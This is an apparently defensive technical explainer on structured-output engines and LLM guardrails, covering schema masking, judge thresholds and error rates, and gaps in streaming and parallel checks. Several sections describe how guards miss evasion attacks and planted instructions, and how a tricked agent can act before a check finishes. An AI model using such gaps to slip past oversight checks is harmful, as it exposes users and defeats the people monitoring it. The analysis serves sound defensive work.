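*Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, published by the company .txt, is less favourable to Guidance. It compares token masks on 5,047 schemas and reports no provable errors for .txt's own engine, dotjson, but millions for both XGrammar and Guidance's underlying engine. An error is either a valid token that an engine blocks or an invalid token that it allows. The totals are hard to interpret because a mask covers the whole vocabulary at every step, so one faulty rule could produce thousands of errors. The company has a commercial interest, but it is right that validating outputs can't detect over-constraint. If an engine blocks the correct answer and the model writes a different valid one, the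 output still passes validation.

*XGrammar-2* (2026) also used JSONSchemaBench, but to measure speed. The new engine compiled most of the schemas within a millisecond, but that doesn't show whether it enforces more of a developer's rules than before.

Hosted services also have gaps. *ExtractBench* (2026) repeated 210 data extractions with the structured output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each provider supported only part of JSON Schema and rejected some schemas. None of the outputs for company financial filings, which used a 369-field schema, was valid. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes that the strictness of schema enforcement varies by vendor and version, so developers should retest their schemas after an update.

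A constrained decoding engine may skip some schema keywords, which is a good reason to validate the finished output against the full schema as well. Validation takes little time and catches violations of any skipped keyword that the validator supports.

### Truncated output and refusals

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide says that responses will always adhere to the developer's schema and that developers don't need to validate them. It later says that a response may not match the schema if it hits the token limit or if the model refuses for safety reasons.

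Truncation is possible because masking ensures only that the text so far can still become valid. Schneider's monitors have the same limit, since they can prevent bad steps but can't ensure that a program finishes. If generation stops at `{"order": 48213, "rea`, every token was legal but the result is useless. This failure is usually easy to detect because the text won't parse, but it becomes harder if the application repairs broken JSON by adding the missing brackets. A list of five orders cut off after the second then becomes a valid list of two.

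In *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), 96.2 per cent of the JSON outputs from open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) were valid under constrained decoding, but only 81.4 per cent of the LaTeX outputs were. A correct mask should make every completed output valid, so truncation may also explain the invalid ones.

OpenAI deliberately lets refusals bypass the schema and makes them detectable by a program, so the application should check for a refusal before it reads any fields. An engine that doesn't allow this blocks a refusal like any other text that doesn't fit the schema, so the model has to fill in the fields anyway. It also has to fill them in when information is missing. If a customer asks for a refund without giving an order number, but the shop's schema requires an integer, the model has to produce one, which may be invented. The developer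 can prevent this by allowing an empty value or adding an "information missing" option.

### Valid form, false content

Chavan tested five small models on 14 tasks and scored form and content separately. Without masking, the models produced valid output on 11 to 14 tasks. With either Outlines or XGrammar, all five produced valid output on all 14.

Content improved too, but less. On one task, two models had written prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. Masking forced them to write 4.98, and their content score on that task rose from 0 to 1. Another task required two tool calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search, with or without masking, because the schema required only one call. A larger model made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, even though the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

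With 14 tasks, one task changes a model's score by 7 percentage points, so the exact scores don't mean much and the examples are more informative. Raising the minimum to two calls would have forced the smallest model to make a second call, but not to write a useful email. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) likewise points out that JSONSchemaBench measures coverage and efficiency, but not whether the values are accurate.

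A developer can turn some rules about content into rules about form. For example, the shop could generate a new schema for each conversation that permits only the logged-in customer's order numbers. The model could still pick the wrong order, but only from among that customer's own. Arjmandi's engine, GRID, does something similar for databases by building the grammar from the existing tables and columns and the commands that a user's role allows. The model therefore can't produce a query that deletes data for a user who may only read it. But Arjmandi proves that no mask of this kind can enforce rules about which columns a role may read. GRID checks those rules on the finished query and has the model repair any violation, which combines masking with validate-and-retry.

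### Effects on answer quality

Masking removes only invalid tokens, so it seems that it could only help. Nguyen and colleagues prove a version of this for cases where the correct answer satisfies the schema and the model's reasoning is already fixed. Masking then changes the probability of the correct answer from P to P/Z\*, where Z\* is the product of Z, the total probability of the valid tokens, over each step on the way to that answer. Each Z is at most 1, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall.

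However, the probability of a valid but wrong answer can rise much more. Suppose the customer's kettle arrived broken, and the model would write the reason as "defective" 60 per cent of the time, "broken" 35 per cent and "delayed" 5 per cent, but the schema permits only "broken" and "delayed". If "defective" and "delayed" both start with the token "de", that token has a probability of 65 per cent, and the engine allows it because "delayed" is valid. Once the model has written "de", the mask leaves only "delayed", so the shop records a late delivery 65 per cent of the time.

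The correct answer, "broken", still has a probability of 35 per cent, as the theorem requires. But the mask turns most of the errors from "defective", which any validator would reject, into valid requests with a false reason. Sampling whole answers and discarding the invalid ones would have given "broken" 87.5 per cent of the time.

Listing the permitted reasons in the prompt should make this much rarer, because the model will then seldom start writing "defective". *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that the distortion depends on how much probability the model already gives to valid continuations. It proposes letting the model write an unconstrained draft first, then generate the structured answer with that draft in its context. On a set of school maths problems, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's share of answers that were both correct and valid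 from 15 to 39 per cent.

Experiments disagree about how much constraints reduce quality in practice. Geng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B three reasoning tasks. None of the four open-source engines lowered its accuracy on any task, and Guidance raised it by more than 3 percentage points on each. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that a general JSON grammar worked better than no constraint on 100 data tasks, and that a grammar for the specific schema worked better still. Nguyen and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that masking matched or improved accuracy as long as the prompt and the required format stayed the same.

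Lee and colleagues measured a loss of accuracy, but they attribute most of it to the prompt's request for a particular format. Their six open-weight models averaged 61.5 per cent accuracy when they could answer freely, 57.3 per cent when asked for a format, and 55.7 per cent when masking was added. A developer who compares only free and constrained answers measures both effects together and may attribute to masking a loss that comes mainly from the prompt.

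Lee and colleagues still found a small loss from masking, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found gains. Part of this difference probably comes from scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a program can't extract it from the output, so masking can raise the score by making answers readable. Lee and colleagues search the raw text for the answer if parsing fails, which removes most of that advantage. The shop's payment system can't use an answer it can't parse, so the scoring by Nguyen and colleagues is closer to what a developer cares about.

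Some results are much worse than the averages. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), structured output helped weaker models, but the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes 4 405B, a very large model, fell from 92.5 to 35 per cent. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss from format requests in three recent commercial models. Yet one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 percentage points on maths problems when constrained by an XML grammar, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem. These cases support the argument in *The Constraint Tax* (2026) that such measurements describe the model, prompt, decoder, schema and validator together. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which suggests that large losses are exceptions. But developers can't tell in advance whether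 a particular combination will cause a large loss, so it needs testing.

The most dependable remedy is to let the model reason freely and apply the schema only to the final answer. Lee and colleagues did this with a second call that reformats a free answer. The second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2, but used about twice as many tokens. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that switches the mask on partway through a single response and adds fewer than 15 tokens. The schema then doesn't cover the reasoning, so the application has to discard the reasoning or check it separately before anyone reads it.

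## Constraints on meaning: classifiers and model judges

A parser can check whether a refund request is valid JSON, but not whether a reply gives legal advice. For rules about meaning, a guardrail library uses a trained classifier or a model judge, and either can miss violations or block acceptable text. The miss rate is the share of violations that the check passes, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable texts that it flags.

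To measure these rates, someone has to decide which texts break the rule, and people don't always agree. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a safety benchmark for 13 language settings and kept an example only if at least four of five language models gave it the same label. Human annotators who labelled a sample agreed with those labels 81.6 per cent of the time on average. A guard's benchmark score therefore measures its agreement with the labels, some of which may be wrong.

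### From text to score to verdict

A classifier usually gives a reply a score between 0 and 1, and the developer sets the threshold at which that score counts as a violation. A reply that scores 0.62 for legal advice fails at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.7.

Model judges give their results in several ways. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe", so the developer has no score to adjust. Ray prompted general-purpose models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely a proposed action was to violate a policy, and divided the answer by 100. Decision models, such as TypeSafe's Jev, read a text together with a question and return a probability for each possible answer without writing anything. *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, a test by the email security company Abnormal, reports that an answer from such a model costs about as much as reading the input.

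Small details of this conversion can affect enforcement. Ray's program assigns a score of 0.5 if the judge's answer contains no usable number, so the gate blocks the action at a threshold of 0.5 but allows it at 0.7. A developer who raises the threshold to reduce false blocks may not realise that this also allows every action for which the judge gave no usable number.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a check for legal advice scores ten of the shop's replies. The five that break the rule score 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five that follow it score 0.65, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

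| Threshold | Violations missed | Good replies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.8 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

No threshold here can block every violation without also blocking a good reply, because one good reply (perhaps one that mentions a customer's legal rights in passing) scores higher than two of the violations.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the probability that a text is a violation, M the harm from a miss and F the harm from a false block. Blocking is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which gives a threshold of F/(F + M). If leaking a card number does the shop 19 times as much harm as blocking a good reply, the threshold should be 0.05. This assumes that the scores are calibrated (for example, that 80 per cent of the texts that score 0.8 are violations), but many classifiers' scores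 aren't.

The default threshold of 0.5 is right only if false positives and false negatives are equally harmful and the scores are calibrated. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) report seeing people keep this default without checking whether it works well for their task.

Ray measured the tradeoff between missed violations and false blocks on 60 labelled tool calls. At one threshold, a judge with 3 billion parameters missed 14.6 per cent of violations and blocked 9 per cent of acceptable actions. Two stricter thresholds reduced misses to 11.8 and 6.9 per cent, but raised false blocks to 15 and 58 per cent. A judge with 7 billion parameters missed 6.4 per cent of violations and blocked only 3 per cent of acceptable actions, so replacing the judge helped far more than moving the threshold. In Ray's comparison of 23 judges on another set, however, size didn't predict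 how well a judge separated violations from acceptable requests.

Developers who can tolerate very few false blocks may have to accept many misses. Abnormal, an email security vendor, removes emails from the inbox when a model flags them as attacks, so it looks at thresholds where 99 per cent of flagged emails really are attacks. It tested 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails based on difficult real cases, and most caught only a small fraction of the attacks at that setting. This is a vendor's test of email filtering on private data, but a shop that almost never wants to block a good customer has the same problem.

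### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on how common violations are as well as on the guard. Suppose the shop receives 100,000 requests a day and 0.5 per cent of them break a rule. Its guard catches 85 per cent of violations and flags 9 per cent of good requests, the rates Ray measured for Llama Guard 3 on the 60 labelled tool calls.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
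|---|---|---|---|
| Violating requests | 425 | 75 | 500 |
| Good requests | 8,955 | 90,545 | 99,500 |
| All requests | 9,380 | 90,620 | 100,000 |

Only about 4.5 per cent of the requests the shop blocks are violations, or one for every 21 good requests, and 75 violations still get through each day. Good requests outnumber violations by 199 to 1, so blocking even a modest share of them means many mistaken blocks.

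Ray's sample is small, so the guard's true rates could differ by several percentage points. But a better catch rate wouldn't change the result much. A guard that caught all 500 violations and still flagged 9 per cent of good requests would have a precision of 5.3 per cent. At the original catch rate, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.4 per cent for half of the blocks to be justified.

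Benchmarks can hide this problem because they often contain similar numbers of violations and good requests. On a test set split evenly between the two, about 90 per cent of the same guard's flags would be right. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a guard that never flags anything would be right on 99.5 per cent of the shop's requests, compared with 91 per cent for this guard.

Precision also changes with the traffic. If an attack raised the share of violations to 10 per cent, about half of the same guard's blocks would be justified. On an ordinary day, though, the shop may prefer a milder action than blocking, such as asking the customer to rephrase or running a second check. Human review would take about 156 staff hours a day at one minute per flag.

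### Different violations, different error rates

A guard's miss rate varies from rule to rule. Ray also tested Llama Guard 3 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents whose data contains planted instructions. The guard caught 54 per cent of 35 planted goals and flagged 10 per cent of 97 legitimate user tasks. If all of the shop's 500 daily violations were of this kind, the guard would stop 270 instead of 425, with almost the same false-block rate.

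Llama Guard was trained to recognise categories of harmful content, but an instruction to send a payment may contain nothing harmful and be a violation only because it came from a web page rather than the user. The judges' input in this test didn't include the source, so some violations may have been impossible to recognise.

Ray therefore ran another experiment with 123 pairs of tool calls. Both calls in a pair had the same action and instruction, but one attributed the instruction to the user and the other to untrusted data. The judge with 3 billion parameters usually failed to use this information, giving both versions the same risk score in 108 pairs. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the version attributed to untrusted data a higher score in 116 pairs.

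Recent general-purpose models also make many errors as judges. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested several on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. These are the results before any attempt at evasion:

| Judge | Violations caught | Good requests flagged | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 4.6 s |
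| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 3.9 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 11.1 s |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 8.7 s |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 23.9 s |

The margins of error are about 8 percentage points, so many of these differences could be due to chance, but Jev's false-block rate is clearly higher than GLM-5.2's. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, did no better than the GLM models. Jev was by far the fastest, which matters if the customer has to wait for the verdict.

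Red Hat's *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (October 2026) also compares Jev with other guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. The other guardrails are Red Hat's own, so this is a vendor's comparison. A developer choosing between them should repeat it on the application's own traffic, after adjusting the thresholds so that both have the same false-block rate. Otherwise one may seem to catch more violations only because its threshold is lower.

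### The same guard at different stages

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, object that evaluations mostly report how well a guardrail stops attacks and often ignore its cost and its effect on ordinary users. They propose measuring three things together:

- Security has two measures. The pass guardrail rate is the share of attacks that the guard classifies as safe. The attack success rate is the share that get past the guard and also produce a harmful answer.
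- Efficiency covers the extra delay and the extra graphics-processor memory that the guard requires.
- Utility is the false-block rate on harmless queries.

The two security measures differ because the main model may refuse a request that the guard let through. A low attack success rate may therefore result more from the model's training than from the guard, and a developer who switches to another model could lose that protection. The survey compares widely used guards on all three kinds of measure. It also tests them on prompt injection, because it identifies a general lack of universality as a critical limitation of existing guardrails.

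Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, used similar measures for agents that control robots in a simulated household. They attached six guards, one at a time, to the same agent and gave it 300 safe tasks and 300 unsafe ones, altering the unsafe tasks with five kinds of attack. Some guards read the user's instruction, others the agent's plan, and others each action just before it happened.

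Llama Guard 3 Vision, a version of Llama Guard that can also process images, ran at two of these stages:

| What the guard read | Safe tasks blocked | Attacks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 2.68% | 40.00% |
| Instruction and camera image | 1.67% | 54.46% |
| Plan | 21.67% | 44.42% |
| Plan and camera image | 11.71% | 66.11% |

When the guard checked the plan instead of the instruction, it produced eight times as many false blocks and caught no more attacks, possibly because the plan for a harmless task, such as cooking dinner, lists every step that involves a knife or a stove. The false-block rate at one stage is therefore a poor predictor of the rate at another, even for the same guard and tasks.

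Adding the camera image reduced false blocks but let more attacks through, much as a higher threshold would. The paper suggests that the image mostly shows ordinary household objects, which may lead the guard to rate a dangerous instruction as less dangerous.

RoboSafe stopped the most attacks, letting 7 per cent through, but it also blocked 91 per cent of the safe tasks. The agent completed 65 per cent of safe tasks without a guard and 11 per cent with RoboSafe. At the other extreme, AgentSpec blocked 3 per cent of safe tasks and let 80 per cent of attacks through.

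The paper ranks the guards by the average of five measures. Llama Guard, when used to check the instruction, came first, and RoboSafe came last. The order was the same with a different model controlling the agent. But the average gives each measure equal weight, so Llama Guard could come first despite letting 40 per cent of attacks through. Half of those attacks failed for other reasons, so 20 per cent of all attacks ended in harm, compared with 48 per cent without any guard. A developer who cares much more about fires than about delays would need to weight the measures differently.

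### Harmless documents can change the verdict

The shop's assistant adds passages from its documents to the prompt, and a check may receive these passages along with the customer's message. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how such passages affect the check's verdict. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each. Five guards then judged each query once on its own and once with the passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models, prompted to act as judges.

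Adding a Wikipedia passage to a harmful request doesn't make the request acceptable, so the verdict should not change. For these input checks, the flip rate, which is the share of queries whose verdict did change, averaged 10.9 per cent and ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. On average, 72 per cent of the flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the miss rate rose by about 7 percentage points.

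She and her colleagues also tested output checks, using 54,179 replies from eight models. The guard judged each reply twice alongside the query, once with the passages and once without. The verdict changed in 8.4 per cent of cases on average. The researchers labelled 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64 per cent turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

A guard may rank well for stability on inputs but poorly on outputs, or the reverse. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on inputs, at 24 per cent, but the lowest of the three Llama Guards on outputs. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable guard on inputs and the least stable on outputs, where about 15 per cent of its verdicts changed.

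Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause. One passage was enough to change many verdicts, and adding up to nine more usually made little difference. For most output checks, random passages changed slightly fewer verdicts than relevant ones, but for input checks the effect varied from guard to guard. She and colleagues tried two remedies, more reasoning by the guard and a prompt that mentioned the added context, but neither helped much.

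The shop can avoid part of the problem by checking the customer's message before adding any passages, and checking the passages separately. This doesn't work for every rule. A check on whether a reply agrees with the refund policy needs to read the policy, so the developer should measure that check's error rates with typical documents included.

### Repeating the same request

Some verdicts change even when the input stays the same. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness a program uses to pick the model's next token. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, which should produce the same verdict every time but often doesn't.

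*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper attributes the remaining changes to the provider's servers, where rounding can vary slightly depending on which other requests the hardware is processing. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this variation can change which one the model selects.

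Model judges give inconsistent verdicts mainly in borderline cases. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 prompts, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature 0. All ten verdicts agreed for 40 prompts. For the other ten prompts, about a third of the pairs of runs disagreed.

Both of those experiments tested judges of general answer quality, but safety judges have the same problem. *Same Attack, Different Judge* sent each unaltered case to every judge two more times. General-purpose language models changed 4.0 to 8.6 per cent of their verdicts. Jev changed 1 per cent on the JailbreakBench requests, and neither Jev nor Llama Guard 3 changed any on a second task. A repeatable verdict can still be wrong, and Llama Guard 3 missed 46 per cent of the planted goals in Ray's AgentDojo test.

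In the shop, a customer whose message is blocked may send it again. If a borderline violation has a 30 per cent chance of passing each time, it has about a 66 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Blocking a message once in a test therefore doesn't show that the library will always block it.

Developers can run the judge three times and take the majority verdict. If each run is independently right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. This triples the cost, and it doesn't help with messages that the judge usually gets wrong.

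Random changes also complicate experiments. If a judge changes 8 per cent of its verdicts at random, an experiment in which 5 per cent change after some alteration hasn't shown that the alteration had any effect. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) therefore reruns each judge on identical input to measure this baseline, and counts only changes above it. It also records the model version and the date, because a provider may update the model behind a hosted service. When a lenient policy replaced a strict one in its tests, every changed verdict went from unsafe to safe, as it should.

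### Languages other than English

A shop that tests its guard only in English may overestimate how well it works for customers who use other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of models scored highest in English, and calls English results a "deceptive ceiling". The best English F1 score, which combines precision with the share of violations caught, was 98.56 out of 100.

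F1 doesn't distinguish missed violations from blocked harmless requests, and either error can happen in another language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how guards can learn from their training data to score text as more unsafe just because it is in a non-Latin script. A guard with this fault would block too many harmless messages in Arabic or Japanese. The paper therefore reports misses and false blocks separately for each language, using a benchmark of about 29,000 examples in 17 languages.

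*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in 10 languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. The experiment measured the models' own refusals, not separate guards, but it is a reason to test each language instead of assuming that safety is highest in English and declines steadily in languages with less training data.

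Translating an English test set may not be enough, because rules can differ between countries. Zhao and colleagues took their rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions and generated the examples directly in each language. Some of the safe requests mention dangerous subjects for a legitimate purpose, which reveals guards that react to particular words. Their own guard, BabelGuard-7B, had a higher F1 on this benchmark than the 11 others, but it had an advantage because they had trained it on 31,000 examples from the same project.

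An overall miss rate can hide a serious failure in a less common language. If 5 per cent of the shop's violations are in Turkish and the guard misses half of those but only 15 per cent of the rest, its overall miss rate is just under 17 per cent.

### Combining checks

Developers usually run several checks and block a text if any of them flags it. Suppose the shop has five checks for five different rules, and each wrongly flags 2 per cent of good requests. If their errors are independent, the chance that a good request passes all five is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4 per cent, so together they block about 9.6 per cent of good requests. The total would be 2 per cent if all five checks wrongly flagged the same requests, and 10 per cent if no two checks flagged the same good request. To keep the total at 2 per cent with independent errors, each check would need a false-block rate of about 0.4 per cent.

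Adding checks for other rules causes more false blocks without reducing the first check's misses. Reducing those requires a second check for the same rule. If two checks each miss 15 per cent of violations independently, both miss the same violation only 2.25 per cent of the time. In the shop, missed violations would fall from 75 a day to 11. This is a strong case for layering checks if they fail on different texts, but if they miss the same violations, they still miss 15 per cent together.

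Even with independent errors, adding a second check may mean blocking more good requests or missing more violations. Suppose the shop adds a second guard that, like the first, catches 85 per cent of violations and flags 9 per cent of good requests. The shop can block a request if either guard flags it, or only if both do.

| Rule for blocking | Violations caught | Good requests blocked | Share of blocks justified |
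|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 425 | 8,955 | 4.5% |
| Either of two guards | 489 | 17,104 | 2.8% |
| Both guards | 361 | 806 | 31% |

Blocking a request if either guard flags it stops 64 more violations but also blocks about 8,150 more good requests, or 128 for each extra violation stopped. Requiring both guards to flag a request makes the blocks far more accurate, but the shop misses 139 violations a day instead of 75. Requiring both also costs less to run, because the second guard checks only the requests that the first one flagged.

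Assuming that judges are independent is often too optimistic, since many learn from similar data. When Ray compared judges from seven vendors, they agreed with one another more than with the benchmark's labels. This could mean that the judges share blind spots, or that the labels measure something other than the risk the judges were rating, and Ray doesn't claim to know which. Averaging the scores of three judges only slightly raised the probability of scoring a random violation above a random acceptable request, from 0.814 for the best single judge to 0.839.

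Deliberate evasion can make several judges fail together. In Ray's main evasion test, a single fixed alteration raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. In a smaller test on 34 violations that a judge had flagged before alteration, evasion raised the miss rates of two judges by 45 and 64 points. When a flag from either judge was enough to block the text, the miss rate still rose by 41 points, so the second judge added little protection. This small, selected sample doesn't show that combining judges always fails.

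A second check is more likely to help if it uses different information or a different method. For the rule against sending card numbers, the shop could add a pattern check that compares the reply with the numbers on file.

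## Content that a check never sees or sees too late

Enforcement requires what security engineers call mediation, which means content must pass through the check before it can have any effect. Mediation fails if the check never receives the text or receives it only after the customer has read it.

### Streaming in NeMo Guardrails

Chat applications usually stream replies, displaying them while the model is still writing. This conflicts with checking the whole reply, which can't start until the model has finished. By default, NeMo Guardrails generates and checks the entire reply before returning it. If a developer requests a stream from a configuration with output checks but hasn't turned on streaming for those checks, the library raises an error.

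Once the developer switches it on, the library checks the reply in pieces. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes the steps:

1. The library collects tokens until it has a chunk of 200 (the `chunk_size` setting).
2. If `stream_first` is on, the customer receives the chunk and then the output checks run on it. If it is off, the checks run first and the customer receives the chunk only if it passes.
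3. The library keeps the last 50 tokens (`context_size`) and puts them in front of the next chunk, for the checks only. The first check therefore covers tokens 1 to 200, the second 151 to 400 and the third 351 to 600.
4. If a check blocks a chunk, the library sends an error object in JSON and ends the stream.

These values were the defaults in October 2026, with `stream_first` on, and NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* lists the same ones for version 0.21.0. Developers have to turn streaming on themselves, but unless they also turn `stream_first` off, customers receive text before the library checks it.

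With these settings, the customer receives at least 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, before the first output check runs. Many support replies are shorter than that. The library processes leftover tokens when the stream ends, so the customer receives all of a short reply before any check.

NVIDIA's configuration guide says the library fills a chunk before sending it, but NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* says each token goes to the user as the model generates it, while a copy goes into the buffer for checking. In both descriptions, 200 tokens go to the user before the first check.

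### Violations wider than the window

After the first chunk, each check examines at most 250 tokens, so no check covers all of a violation that is spread over more text than that. Suppose the shop forbids replies that reveal both a customer's name and home address. If a reply gives the name in its first paragraph and the address 300 tokens later, no check finds both, so the reply passes.

Shorter violations can also be split across checks. Consecutive checks overlap by 50 tokens, so a violation of up to 51 tokens always fits inside one check. After the first chunk, a longer violation of L tokens, up to 250, fits at (251 − L)/200 of the possible starting positions. That is about 75 per cent for a violation of 100 tokens and about 25 per cent for one of 200. A check may still recognise a violation from a fragment, but it has less text to work with.

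Turning `stream_first` off doesn't change any of this, and it doesn't fully prevent exposure. If a card number starts at token 198, the first chunk includes only the number's opening digits, so it passes the check and goes to the customer. The second check receives the full number because context carries over from the first chunk, and it blocks the rest.

With smaller chunks, a check sees less text at once. NVIDIA recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as tests for invented facts, and warns that chunks of 128 tokens may miss violations that cross a boundary. Its low-latency example uses chunks of 50 tokens with 20 carried over, which guarantees only that a violation of up to 21 tokens, about one sentence, stays whole. Developers who construct the buffer directly in Python get a default chunk size of only 10 and a context of 5, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.buffer*.

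A judge may also be less accurate on chunks than on whole replies. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) notes that existing detectors of harmful content take complete outputs, and proposes a monitor for partial ones, trained on about 29,000 prompts and responses with labels on individual tokens. A developer who measured a judge's error rates on complete replies should therefore measure them again on chunks.

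Purpose-built monitors can act much earlier than a 200-token chunk allows. *SentGuard* (2026) checks a reply sentence by sentence. On five benchmarks, its first "unsafe" decision came after 5 to 27 per cent of the response on average, counting only the unsafe responses it caught. On the benchmark with the latest decisions, stopping early saved 64 tokens on average, which implies replies of roughly 90 tokens. Such a reply would end before filling NeMo Guardrails' default chunk.

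*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to estimate how harmful a reply's likely continuations are, so that it can stop the reply before a violation appears. The guard intervened on time more often, and missed fewer unsafe responses, than a comparable guard that looks for the point where a violation begins. But a guard that relies on forecasts can also stop a reply that would have turned out fine, such as a warning that describes a dangerous way to repair a kettle.

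### When the verdict comes too late

NVIDIA acknowledges in its post that objectionable text might already have reached the user when a check blocks it, and leaves the calling application to handle this. The application has to recognise the error object in the stream and decide what to do with the text on the screen. An application that prints whatever arrives would show the user a line of JSON underneath the objectionable text.

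Removing the text from the screen limits the exposure but doesn't undo it. *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that someone can read a leaked phone number or take a screenshot even if the text appears only briefly. If the stream feeds a speech program, there is no on-screen text to remove.

OpenAI Guardrails also leaves streaming off by default, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that once it is on, "violative content may briefly appear before guardrails trigger". Amazon Bedrock's default is safer. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Bedrock holds chunks back until the scan finishes, unless the developer chooses an asynchronous mode.

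Gateways are separate programs that relay traffic between applications and model providers, and two of them handle streamed replies in opposite ways. According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, the AISIX gateway holds back a streamed reply, in full or one window at a time, whenever a check can block it. Portkey forwards the entire reply, then runs the checks and sends the result in an extra chunk. It calls these checks informational only, so enforcement is up to the application.

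| Toolkit, with streaming on | What the customer may receive before the check |
|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails, default order | The first 200 tokens, or all of a shorter reply |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Text as the model writes it |
| Amazon Bedrock, default mode | Nothing from an unchecked chunk |
| AISIX, with a blocking check | Only content the gateway can't read |
| Portkey | The whole reply |

Speed is the reason to accept this exposure. In a small test of 20 requests to GPT-4o, NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a mean wait for the first token of 0.55 with streaming and 3.68 without, presumably in seconds. The streaming runs left `stream_first` on, which is the default, so the test doesn't measure how much of that gain would remain with it off.

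A rough calculation suggests that a library could check text before releasing it and still keep much of the speed of streaming. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second, a reply has 600 tokens, and each check takes half a second. If the library checks the whole reply at once, the customer waits 12.5 seconds to see any text. If it checks chunks of 200 tokens, the first text appears after 4.5 seconds, and with chunks of 50 it appears after 1.5. That seems a reasonable wait for a rule like the ban on card numbers, where a single exposure does the damage. A shop might prefer immediate text for a rule about tone, but `stream_first` applies to all the output checks in a configuration, so the shop can't set it separately for each rule.

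### Input checks that run alongside the model

OpenAI's preflight stage finishes checking the input before the model call starts, so a blocked message uses no model tokens and can't cause any action, but every customer has to wait for the check.

Running the check in parallel, as OpenAI Guardrails does in its input stage, removes most of that wait. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, also does this by default through its `runInParallel` setting. In documentation from March 2026, OpenAI warns that the model "may already have consumed tokens or run tools" by the time a check triggers. Suppose a message tricks the shop's assistant into issuing a refund. If the model calls the refund tool after one second and the check takes two, the check raises an exception and halts the run only after the money has been sent.

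NeMo Guardrails' option for generating an answer while the input checks run, called speculative generation, holds the reply until the verdict. NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* describes it as a race:

- If the check finishes first and blocks the message, the library cancels the model call.
- If the check finishes first and passes the message, the library waits for the reply.
- If the model finishes first, the library waits for the verdict and discards the reply if the message is unsafe.

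Output checks then run as usual. A tool call the model requests is part of its reply, so the application can't execute it before the verdict. A tool the provider runs on its own servers during the model call, such as web search, would be an exception.

| How the input check runs | Message reaches the model before the verdict | Blocked requests can cost tokens | Application can run a tool before the verdict |
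|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | No | No | No |
| In parallel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In parallel, reply held back | Yes | Yes | No |

Withholding the reply doesn't undo sending the message to the model, so the shop still has to mask card numbers before the call.

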